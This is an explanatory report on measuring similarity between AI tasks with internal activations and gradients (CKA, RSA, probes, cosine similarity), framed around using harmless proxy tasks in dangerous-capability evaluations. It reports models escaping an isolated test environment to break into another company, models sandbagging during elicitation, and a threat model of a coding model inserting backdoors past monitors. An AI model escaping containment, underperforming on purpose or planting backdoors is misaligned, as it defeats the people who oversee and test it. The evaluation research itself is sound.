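# Representation and gradient based measures of similarity between AI tasks

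## Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and what sharing a capability could mean

Representation and gradient based measures of task similarity compare two tasks using the internal workings of a trained AI model, rather than the tasks' wording or the model's scores. Machine learning researchers developed most of these measures for purposes other than safety, such as predicting which earlier training would help a model with a new task. The measures matter for AI safety because people who test models for dangerous abilities can rarely run the dangerous task itself. They run a substitute task instead, and their conclusions about the dangerous task hold only if both tasks depend on the same ability.

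Here, a task is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring the outputs. The target task is the dangerous one whose outcome the evaluator wants to know, and the proxy task is the harmless one the evaluator runs instead. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives an example. An evaluator cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, but can give the model a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

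The closest stand-ins are in cybersecurity, where evaluators can build a fictional company's network and let a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one with strong controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, made by OpenAI, took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started from a machine with network access but no login, and had to recover an administrator's password hash. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

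Even this test differed greatly from an attack on a real company, because nobody was on duty to respond to the intrusion and the fictional company had no cloud services or real users. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes an easier simulation, a 32-step attack that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI said it could not tell from this whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

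The gap between a harmless stand-in and the dangerous task is wider in biology, and two results suggest how it can mislead an evaluator. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports both. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work at the bench. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the studies differ in more than the task, so the contrast does not measure the gap. Still, an evaluator who had used the written protocol as a proxy for bench work would have predicted an effect that the trial did not find.

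Greater realism also carries risks. In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation found a way out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS argues that after such containment failures, safe tests should not reproduce real dangerous settings perfectly, even where they could.

### The four steps of a capability evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. The developer specifies a risk metric, constructs a proxy task, elicits the model's capabilities on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the original metric.

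The post's example is a model that writes code for a company and might insert backdoors, hidden ways for an attacker to get in later. The risk metric is proportional to the number of backdoors the model inserts over the deployment. For a proxy task, researchers write software engineering problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while other systems monitor it. A red team, people who play the attacker, then prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. The researchers use statistics and game theory to estimate conservatively how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

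Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. It separates capability, meaning what a model can do when properly elicited, from what the model tends to do. The difference can be very large. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a case where tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. Most of Redwood Research's post is about this third step, especially whether a model might underperform on purpose.

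The fourth step gets far less space there, though the bound depends on it just as much. If elicitation works perfectly and the model still fails the proxy task, we can conclude nothing about the target task without a premise linking the two. Redwood Research allows for either of two links, that the proxy may be similar to the dangerous tasks or that it may include easier components of them.

If every route to the target task passes through an easier component, and a model cannot do that component, then it cannot do the target task, whatever goes on inside it. But an evaluator can be wrong about which components are necessary. In AISI's fictional company, the expected way in led through externally reachable machines, so an evaluator might well have chosen breaking into one of them as the easier component. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the model fake connections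 from inside the network and reach the protected services directly, without that step.

Similarity, the other tie, requires the two tasks to be alike in whatever respect decides success, even if the proxy is not part of the target. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which lays out a structured argument that a model cannot give novices dangerous help with cyberattacks, states this requirement. Its proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a target system. They are adequate if failure on them implies that the risk is of no concern. The template accepts this if there is reason to believe that the exercises demand steps similar to those of a real attack, or that they strongly predict success at tasks essential to one. As evidence it suggests experiments, expert judgement, and tests of how well people can forecast a model's results under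 new conditions, none of which involve looking inside the model.

It is also much harder to show with proxy tasks that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. *Safety Cases* (2024) observes that developers can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability, since they only need to demonstrate success on proxy tasks. Even that presumes that the proxies are good, as the laboratory trial shows. The dangerous case for a safety argument is a model that fails the proxy but would have succeeded at the target task. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), this could happen because the proxy is too narrow, or because an unconstrained setting may allow approaches that the evaluators never tried.

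The result of a proxy test can depend heavily on its design. David Duvenaud, who worked on such tests with a team at Anthropic, explains in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024) that a narrow task such as misleading a person about a fact may be trivial or close to impossible, depending on whether the person is a trusting novice or an expert. Nobody knows which of the two a real attacker would have to mislead. His team also kept asking whether it was measuring the hard part of the skill. For a large attack, the hard part might be the patience not to strike too early, which a short exercise would not test.

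Some researchers want to replace such judgements with a number. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing tasks in a common space along theoretically chosen dimensions and computing a similarity index from their positions. A proxy would have to predict performance on other tasks within a set range of similarity before anyone used it for a more distant, dangerous target. The paper's example of a passing mark is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on tasks not used to fit the prediction. That is a low threshold for an argument about catastrophic harm. The index also depends on how people describe the tasks, but a model may do quite different things on tasks with nearly the same description, or use the same internal steps for tasks that look unrelated. This is why there is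 interest in measures based on the model itself.

### What a model computes and how it learns

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. They stay fixed while the model is in use, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. The operations are grouped into layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input. The list, or vector, of activations at one layer is also called the layer's representation of the input.

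A network small enough to work through by hand has all of these parts. Consider two harmless tasks that each take a faulty program as input. In the repair task, the model must fix the fault, and in the report task, it must describe the fault so that a programmer can act on it. Let x be 1 if the program reads past the end of a list and 0 otherwise. A single internal unit computes h = a·x, which is the only internal activation. The network produces the right repair with strength r = b·h and the right report with strength p = c·h. The parameters are a, b and c. With a = 1 and b = c = 0.5, x = 1 gives h = 1 and r = p = 0.5.

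The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. If the ideal strength is 1, a common choice for the repair task is ½(1 − r)², which here is 0.125. The gradient is a vector that lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. For the repair task it is (−0.25, −0.5, 0), in the order a, b, c. The negative entries mean that raising a or b slightly would lower the loss, and the zero means that c does not affect repairs. For the report task the gradient is (−0.25, 0, −0.5).

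Training consists of many small steps against the gradient. Fine-tuning continues this procedure after a model's main training, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. One step of size 0.1 on the repair task changes a to 1.025 and b to 0.55, which raises r from 0.5 to about 0.564. Because both outputs depend on a, the step also raises p from 0.5 to 0.5125, even though the network has had no training on reports. This side effect is called transfer, the change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Transfer can also be negative.

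### Cosine similarity and centring

Most of the measures end by comparing two vectors, and the most common comparison is cosine similarity. This is the inner product of the vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result. For the two gradients above, the inner product is 0.0625 and the product of the lengths is 0.3125, so the cosine similarity is 0.2.

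Two texts' representations can have a high cosine similarity just because of a component that all texts share. Let (10, 1, 0) be a model's representation of one text and (10, 0, 1) its representation of another. The inner product is 100 and each vector has length √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Suppose that the first coordinate is 10 for every text and that the other two average 0. Centring, which means subtracting the average (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. A high raw cosine can even hide opposite deviations from the average, as with (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0.98 before centring and −1 after it.

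Real models behave much like this. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that randomly paired representations in the multilingual models it examined had mean cosines from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages appeared to share the most. (Anisotropy means that vectors crowd into a narrow cone.) *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an extreme case in a Mamba model, a type of language model that carries a running state along the text. The final states for ten sentences on subjects as different as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics had a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's word-by-word outputs instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453 for the same sentences, so the apparent similarity of two texts can depend almost entirely on which internal vectors are compared.

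Text length also affects cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models the internal state at each token (a word or piece of a word) as a large fixed vector plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves the fixed vector unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. If c is the squared length of the per-token noise divided by the squared length of the fixed vector, two unrelated texts of n tokens each have a cosine of roughly 1/(1 + c/n). With c = 0.1, that is 0.91 for single tokens and 0.99 for texts of ten tokens. Long transcripts of a model at work would therefore look alike on this measure whatever the work was, which is a problem when comparing a long proxy task with a long target task.

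A quick check for the problem is to divide the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 means that the vectors mostly share one direction. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio, along with the cosine of random pairs, because raw cosines are unreliable for program code as well. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, the ratio was 0.950.

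The same study shows that centring does not always help. It correlated the model's internal distances between groups with survey data. Over all groups together, centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 at one layer. Within groups of a single type, the only comparison the study needed, centring lowered it, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The choice of which average to subtract also matters when comparing tasks. If the average is taken over all kinds of text, repair and report will still share a large component that reflects only that both involve program code, and any two coding tasks will look related. An average over code alone removes that component. The right average depends on which similarity the evaluator wants to ignore.

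### Four meanings of "the same machinery"

Most people would say that repairing a bug and reporting it both rely on the skill of finding it. The claim that a model uses the same internal machinery for both tasks can mean four different things. The small network is enough to distinguish them, but comparing it with a second network helps. The second network has two internal units, h₁ = a₁·x and h₂ = a₂·x, with r = b·h₁ and p = c·h₂, and its parameters have the same values as before (a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = c = 0.5). For any program, the two networks produce the same repair strength and the same report strength.

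The claim may be that the model represents the inputs in the same way for both tasks. This is true in the one-unit network, where a faulty program gives h = 1 in either task. It is also true in the two-unit network, where the activations are (1, 1) for both tasks, even though repair uses only the first unit and report only the second. Most full-size language models process text from left to right, so if the program comes before the instruction to repair or report, the activations over the program are identical by construction, even in a model that can do neither task. Comparisons of activations can test this meaning of the claim. Examples include representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the geometry of two sets of activations on the same inputs. Such comparisons give evidence about what information is present at a layer, but not about whether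 the model uses it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* makes this distinction in its title.

The claim may also be that both tasks need the same parameters to change, which is the meaning closest to transfer. In the one-unit network, the gradients for repair and report have a cosine of 0.2, because both tasks would benefit from a larger a. In the two-unit network, the cosine is 0, and training on repairs has no effect on reports. Comparisons of gradients measure this kind of sharing. So does Fisher information, the average outer product of per-example gradients, which shows which parameters a task is sensitive to.

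But the gradient cosine depends on how far the model has trained. If c is −0.5 in the one-unit network, the network detects the fault but reports the opposite, and the cosine changes from 0.2 to −0.2 even though the shared unit works as before. Once both outputs reach 1, there is no error left to correct, so both gradients are zero and the cosine is undefined. Evaluators usually want to know what a model can already do, but a gradient describes what it still has to learn about a task.

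A third possible meaning is that both behaviours come from the same training data. The sources could differ: a model might have learned to repair code from commit histories, which pair each faulty version with its correction, and to report faults from discussions where programmers describe them. Researchers can investigate this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given more weight. They can then compare the estimates for one task with those for the other.

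Two tasks can share training data without sharing units, and the reverse is also possible. Many web pages describe a bug and give its correction. Such a page would train both halves of the two-unit network at once, and removing it would weaken both behaviours, though they have no unit in common. In the one-unit network, thousands of documents may each have helped to set *a*, so many that losing any one makes no difference. The only documents with a visible influence are then the rarer ones that shaped *b* or *c*, and those differ between the tasks. The lists of influential documents for the two tasks would hardly overlap, even though one unit did the fault-finding for both.

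Most people probably have the remaining meaning in mind, which is that the same components causally produce both answers. Intervening on those components tests this. Setting h to 0 in the one-unit network eliminates both the repair and the report, whereas setting h₁ to 0 in the two-unit network eliminates the repair and leaves the report at 0.5. Interventions on real models are much less clean, partly because a component that serves two tasks can generate a distinct output for each (*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, 2026).

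A task embedding condenses a whole task into one vector so that researchers can compare many tasks by distance. Task embeddings do not add a fifth meaning of sharing a capability, because each has the strengths and faults of the gradients or activations it is made from.

The meanings are partly connected. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations and circuits (subsets of components that carry out a behaviour) as separate levels of description, but it also proves results that relate the similarity of two networks' representations to whether the networks admit equivalent explanations. However, it defines a task as a set of input texts, without specifying which outputs count as good. A capability evaluation needs that specification because the question is whether the model succeeds on the target task.

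Even when two tasks share a capability in the causal sense, testing only one can lead an evaluator to make the serious error of missing the network's ability to do the other. Suppose that b = 0.1 and c = 1 in the one-unit network, and that an answer counts as a success if its strength is at least 0.5. The network fails every repair, with a strength of 0.1, and succeeds at every report, with a strength of 1. Setting h to 0 still brings both outputs down to 0, so the same unit supplies the fault to both. An evaluator who used repair as the proxy for report, after correctly establishing that the two share their fault-finding component, would wrongly conclude that the network is incapable of report.

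## Comparing activations

Activations are the easiest internal quantity to collect, since a model computes them every time it runs. They are harder to compare across networks, because unit 7 of one network has no particular relation to unit 7 of another, and the networks may have different numbers of units. Activations therefore can't be correlated directly, unit by unit. The most common measures instead use the activations within each network to compare the inputs with one another, then check whether the two sets of comparisons agree.

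### Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with computer models. They present the same N inputs to both systems and, within each system, compute the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives each system a list of N(N − 1)/2 distances, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two lists. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (Dwivedi and Roig, 2019) applied the method to AI tasks. It measured distance as one minus the Pearson correlation of two activation vectors, and compared the lists with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances.

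Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of the first system's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the second system. After centring every column, the linear version of the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖cov(X, X)‖ · ‖cov(Y, Y)‖).

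Here cov(X, Y) contains the covariance of every unit in X with every unit in Y, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It equals the cosine similarity between two N × N matrices, one for each system, whose entries are the inner products of the activations for each pair of inputs.

A small example shows what dominates the score. Four programs differ in whether they have a fault, which language they are in and whether they have comments:

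| Program | Fault | Language | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, faulty, with comments | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Python, correct, no comments | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| C, faulty, no comments | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| C, correct, with comments | −1 | −3 | 1 |

Network A has a fault unit and a language unit, and network B has a comments unit and a language unit, with the activations in the table. Sums of products can replace covariances here because the columns already average 0 and the divisor cancels. The two language units give a sum of 36, and every other pair of units across the networks gives 0, so the numerator is 36² = 1,296. Within each network, the units' sums of squares are 4 and 36, so each factor in the denominator is √(4² + 36²) = √1,312. CKA is 1,296/1,312, or 0.99, even though network B has no information about the fault. Without the language units, CKA would be 0.

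RSA with straight-line distances gives 0.5 for the same activations. In both networks, the two programs in the same language are closest together, but the order of the other distances differs. Ranking the distances limits the effect of the language unit's larger scale but doesn't remove it.

Rotating or reflecting one system's activations, reordering its units, or multiplying all its activations by the same number does not change CKA. The same is true of RSA when it uses straight-line distances. Rescaling a single unit changes both scores. Kornblith and colleagues kept this sensitivity on purpose. They proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Older indices based on canonical correlation have this defect, but CKA does not. CKA also correctly matched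 the layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where the older indices failed.

### Two tasks rarely share their inputs

Both scores require each row of X to come from the same input as the corresponding row of Y. This is easy to arrange when comparing two networks, but two tasks usually have different inputs. For example, a multiple-choice question about a pathogen has no counterpart among the problems that arise in laboratory work. Running the pooled inputs of both tasks through the model does not help, because it produces only one table of activations, and the CKA of any table with itself is 1. Even if two tasks share an input, such as a program to repair or report on, the activations over the program would also score 1 if the instruction came last, because the model would process the program before seeing which task to do.

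One solution is to use a separate network for each task. Dwivedi and Roig took 20 image models from a collection called Taskonomy, each trained for a different task, such as recognising objects or estimating the orientation of surfaces. They ran the same 500 images through every model and computed RSA for each pair. The tasks fell into recognisable groups concerned with flat image features, three-dimensional shape and meaning. For the 17 tasks with transfer data, the similarity scores had a mean correlation of 0.70 with transfer performance, which is how well a model trained on one task served as a starting point for another. The model with the highest RSA score was the best starting point for 7 of the 17 tasks and among the best five for 16. A random choice among 16 candidates would be among the best five about a third of the time, so RSA was useful for choosing a starting model.

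Dwivedi and Roig found that comparing activations was useful only at the right depth, because nearly all the tasks looked alike in the early layers. Kornblith and colleagues had also found that early layers learn similar representations on different datasets, while later layers do not. When Dwivedi and Roig compared the tasks' correct answers instead of the models' activations, the tasks grouped by output format rather than by type.

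A more basic drawback for capability evaluations is that someone would have to train a model on the dangerous task to obtain the second network, which a proxy is supposed to make unnecessary. The comparison would also describe two altered copies rather than the model under evaluation. If both copies came from the same base model, their similarity score would start at 1, and light fine-tuning might leave it close to 1 whatever the tasks were. RSA is also symmetric, so it can't show when training on one task helps with another much more than the reverse.

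Within a single model the units do correspond, so we can compare summaries of the activations without the pairing. The simplest summary is each task's mean activation. Mean activations are also a starting point for function vectors, which can make a model perform a task. A second option is to treat the two tasks' covariance matrices as vectors and compute their cosine similarity, which is high if the activations vary in the same directions. A third is to find the k directions in which each task's activations vary most and measure how much the two subspaces overlap. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along the first task's directions, and the columns of V are the same for the second task, the overlap is ‖UᵀV‖²/k.

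The language unit causes the same problem for these summaries. Suppose the activations vary with the fault and the language in one task and with the comments and the language in the other, with the scales given in the table. The cosine of the covariance matrices is again 0.99. The subspace overlap is 1 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2, so the conclusion depends on the analyst's choice of k. Without pairing, the summaries also don't show which input produced which activation. If half the programs are faulty, and the fault unit is 1 for faulty programs in one task and −1 for them in the other, its mean and variance are the same in both tasks.

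A probe, which is a small, usually linear classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from activations, can detect that reversal. They could train a probe to recognise faulty programs from activations in the repair task, then test it on activations in the report task. The inputs may differ as long as the label makes sense for both tasks. If the probe works on the second task, the model represents the fault in the same direction in both, which is more specific evidence than any overall score. As with any comparison of activations, the model may not use that information. In the two-unit network, for example, a probe on the repair unit would recognise the fault during the report task too. The probe may also have learned a coincidence, such as the faulty programs in its training set being longer.

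A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, especially when the probe is moved from one copy of a model to another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a linear decoder on a network's activations and then gradually changed the network's weights in ways that did not affect its output. The decoder's accuracy soon collapsed.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare tasks in terms that people can understand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a programming language. One can list the features active in each task and count how many the tasks share. But if each task activates 40 features, and they share 30 because both involve English and code,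 the overlap is 30 out of 50, or 60%, even though the tasks have no other features in common. The count also leaves out how the model combines the features, and the autoencoder may have no feature for a rare skill, which is a serious gap if that skill is the dangerous one.

### Topic, format and length

Two tasks can score high on all these measures for reasons unrelated to the capability. A biology exam and a laboratory plan, for example, share a vocabulary. Two multiple-choice tests on unrelated subjects both require the model to answer with a single letter, and activations at the last token, where researchers often take them, may mostly reflect that shared format. Length can also raise scores, as it does with the cosine similarity of averaged activations. Scores can also be too low. If the model treats the target task as harmful, its activations may differ from those on the proxy because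 they reflect a coming refusal.

Centring on similar texts removes some of this. A stronger precaution is to include a control task that matches the target in topic, format and length but does not require the capability. If the proxy scores 0.90 against the target and the control scores 0.88, only the difference of 0.02 is evidence about the capability, and that difference may be within the noise.

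Similarity scores mean little without controls. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. To give RSA scores a scale, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with the physical arrangement of vowels, measured from the sound itself. Speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, and simple features computed from the sound spectrum, without learning, had 0.85. Networks with random weights scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33. Without the other scores, a reader might mistake the 0.50 for evidence that an untrained network had learned half of what there is to learn about vowels.

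### High scores from random numbers

CKA can also be high for purely statistical reasons when a layer has many more units than there are inputs. Random activation vectors are then nearly perpendicular to one another, so in both systems each input resembles only itself, and the two n × n matrices of inner products are nearly alike. For two unrelated sets of random activations, each with n inputs and d units, the score is about d/(d + n), which is 0.89 for 500 inputs and 4,096 units. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly in far fewer directions than there are units. But the bias grows as the number of inputs falls, and evaluators are likely to have few examples of a dangerous task.

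*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) showed that the ordinary score depends strongly on the number of columns, even when the matrices are unrelated. It compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random matrices of the same height and between 10 and 250,000 columns. A debiased version of the score corrects for each input's similarity to itself. In language models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to the activations, or shuffling which input went with which, raised the ordinary score but not the debiased one. There is now little reason to use the ordinary score on small samples. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) extends the correction to cases where researchers can record only some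 of the units.

### Tests with known answers

Debiasing makes the estimate more accurate, but the estimate may still not correspond to anything of interest. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that checks this for 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures, using six tests where there was reason to expect certain networks to be similar. Two of the tests use networks that differ only in their random starting point, and check whether similar activations go with similar accuracy or similar outputs. Three use groups of networks with different training, and check whether a measure gives higher scores within a group than between groups. One of these three randomizes some of the labels, another adds artificial cues that give away the answer, and the third varies the training inputs to different degrees. The last test checks whether layers become less similar the further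 apart they are.

The results below are for BERT, a small 2018 language model, on film reviews, and for ResNet18, an image model. The figures for the three group tests are areas under a precision-recall curve, which equal 1 if every same-group pair scores higher than every mixed pair. The other figures are rank correlations.

| Test (Klabunde and colleagues) | CKA, language | RSA, language | CKA, images | RSA, images |
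|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Artificial cues | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Varied training inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The test with artificial cues comes closest to what an evaluator wants to know, because a network that relies on the cue produces its answers differently from one that uses the text. Both measures separated the image models perfectly but did poorly on the language models, where the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64. CKA still ranked first across all the language tests combined, but it ranked eighth for images and 11th for graphs. No measure did well on all the tests.

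The benchmark also differs from the task comparisons this report is concerned with. All the networks are classifiers, the scores come from their last hidden layers, and the largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than in the models whose dangerous capabilities worry people. Most importantly, Klabunde and colleagues compare networks rather than tasks, and none of their tests starts with two tasks whose shared capabilities are known.

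### The choice of inputs

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of what to compare has a larger effect than the choice of measure, although much of the debate is about the measure. An analyst decides which inputs to include and how to group them before computing any distances, and the mathematical properties of RSA or CKA apply only to what happens afterwards.

Their study of vowels covers 15 languages and measures how much better trained speech models capture the arrangement of vowels than simple spectral features do. In the analysis of groupings, the average gap was 0.0545. They then repeated the comparison with different sets of English vowel categories. The gaps from two random sets of five categories differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average gap itself. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005.

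The choice of measure mattered less in this setting. RSA, CKA and a third measure, Procrustes, ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained networks and the image model, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, so part of the agreement came from easy distinctions. Rankings were more stable than the size of the gap when the categories changed, but only with enough categories. The rankings of all 27 representations had a correlation of 0.93 between two random sets of 14 categories, and 0.54 between two sets of five.

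Coarse groupings also made weak systems look better. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. An evaluator who groups a model's work into broad categories such as "reconnaissance" and "exploitation" might hide differences between a proxy and a target in the same way. The effect sizes were measured on vowels, and the category results come mostly from English alone, so they may not carry over to language models. But the argument about the order of decisions does not depend on vowels. The choice of inputs for comparing two tasks determines much of the result before anyone applies a measure, and choosing a different measure cannot reverse that.

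### The same function with different activations

The scores can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. A network with a single fault unit has a CKA of 1 with an exact copy of itself. If the copy is given a language unit with activations of 3 and −3, as in the table, but whose outgoing weights are all 0, its outputs stay the same for every program, yet CKA falls to 0.11. Adding the same language unit to two networks, one with only a fault unit and one with only a comments unit, raises their CKA from 0 to 0.99.

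*On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that one can also manipulate CKA heavily in realistic networks without substantially changing what the networks do. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers altered several layers to reach preset CKA scores, with almost no effect on the networks' function. These changes were deliberate, and CKA scores in ordinary networks are not arbitrary. The same survey reports that when researchers deleted neurons from image models, CKA tracked the change in function better than measures based on canonical correlation did. But a developer who needed a high score to justify a proxy would have a reason to manipulate CKA, or might do so unintentionally by training for a high score.

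The opposite problem is that a network can change without changing the scores. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with a second objective that pushed individual units to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Over 20 runs, RSA between the specialised and ordinary networks was 0.961, compared with 0.958 among the ordinary networks, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases. Yet on a measure of how the units are organised, similarity fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks were also somewhat worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28% accuracy, compared with 32%). The networks are tiny, and the second objective directly targeted the property that the researchers then measured. Even so, the experiment shows that two networks can be nearly indistinguishable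 by RSA and CKA and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly when such mismatches can occur in a simple type of network. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps, so its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The middle activations are h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel in the output, but the activations become Qh. The inner product of the activations for two inputs changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′, which is guaranteed to stay the same only if Q is a rotation or reflection. If the network has a fault unit and a language unit that both vary between −1 and 1, and Q triples the language unit, the CKA between the old and new networks is 0.78, even though they compute the same function.

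For most solutions, this freedom is nearly unlimited. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved a task perfectly while the activations for its inputs formed the outline of an elephant. For solutions of this kind, the RSA score between two networks changed unpredictably as the weights moved among equally good values, whether or not the networks computed the same function. But if the weights are as small as they can be while still solving the task, the training data completely determines how similar the activations for different inputs are. The same is true of a second type of solution, in which the activations and output weights together are as small as possible. RSA scores among such networks were stable, but comparing a network of one type with a network of the other gave an imperfect score even when both computed the same function.

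Whether RSA is informative about function therefore depends on which kind of solution training produces. In these linear networks, requiring robustness to noise in the weights favours solutions for which RSA is informative, but requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training tends to produce certain solutions even when the objective does not require them, which may be why real networks often have activations that reflect the structure of their task. Their own nonlinear network had such activations after training on handwritten digits, but they then rearranged them into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's answer for any training image. Activations that reflect task structure are thus common enough to explain why the scores often work, but an evaluator cannot assume that a particular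 model has them.

Activation comparisons describe what a model does now, and they are not enough on their own to determine how training on one task would change its performance on the other.

### Contravariance theory

The contravariance principle offers a theoretical reason to expect networks to be similar internally. According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so the more alike any two solutions must be. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned this into theorems about two networks that solve the same task. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts the activations of one into those of the other without loss, and strongly aligned if the individual units match, apart from their order and scale.

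Under the first theorem, weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for all units whose nonlinear behaviour the task uses. The reason can be seen in ReLU, a common nonlinear unit that outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, which puts a kink in the function at 0. A linear map cannot remove or move a kink, so if both layers agree up to a linear map, the kinks must coincide. The theorem measures a task's hardness by m, the smallest number of nonlinear units that a network of the given design needs in a layer to solve it. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must match. For example, if a task requires 800 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 80% of the layer's units must match.

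Under a second theorem, if the two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, they must be strongly aligned at every earlier layer. The theorem requires the networks to be minimal, meaning that no layer has redundant units, and it can still fail for a set of exceptional weights. That set has measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never fall in it, but training does not draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptional weights, but they leave this question to future work, along with whether real networks are close to minimal. They suspect that m/d is moderate or high in large language models because adding capacity continues to improve the models' predictions, but this evidence is indirect, and they have not calculated m for any real model.

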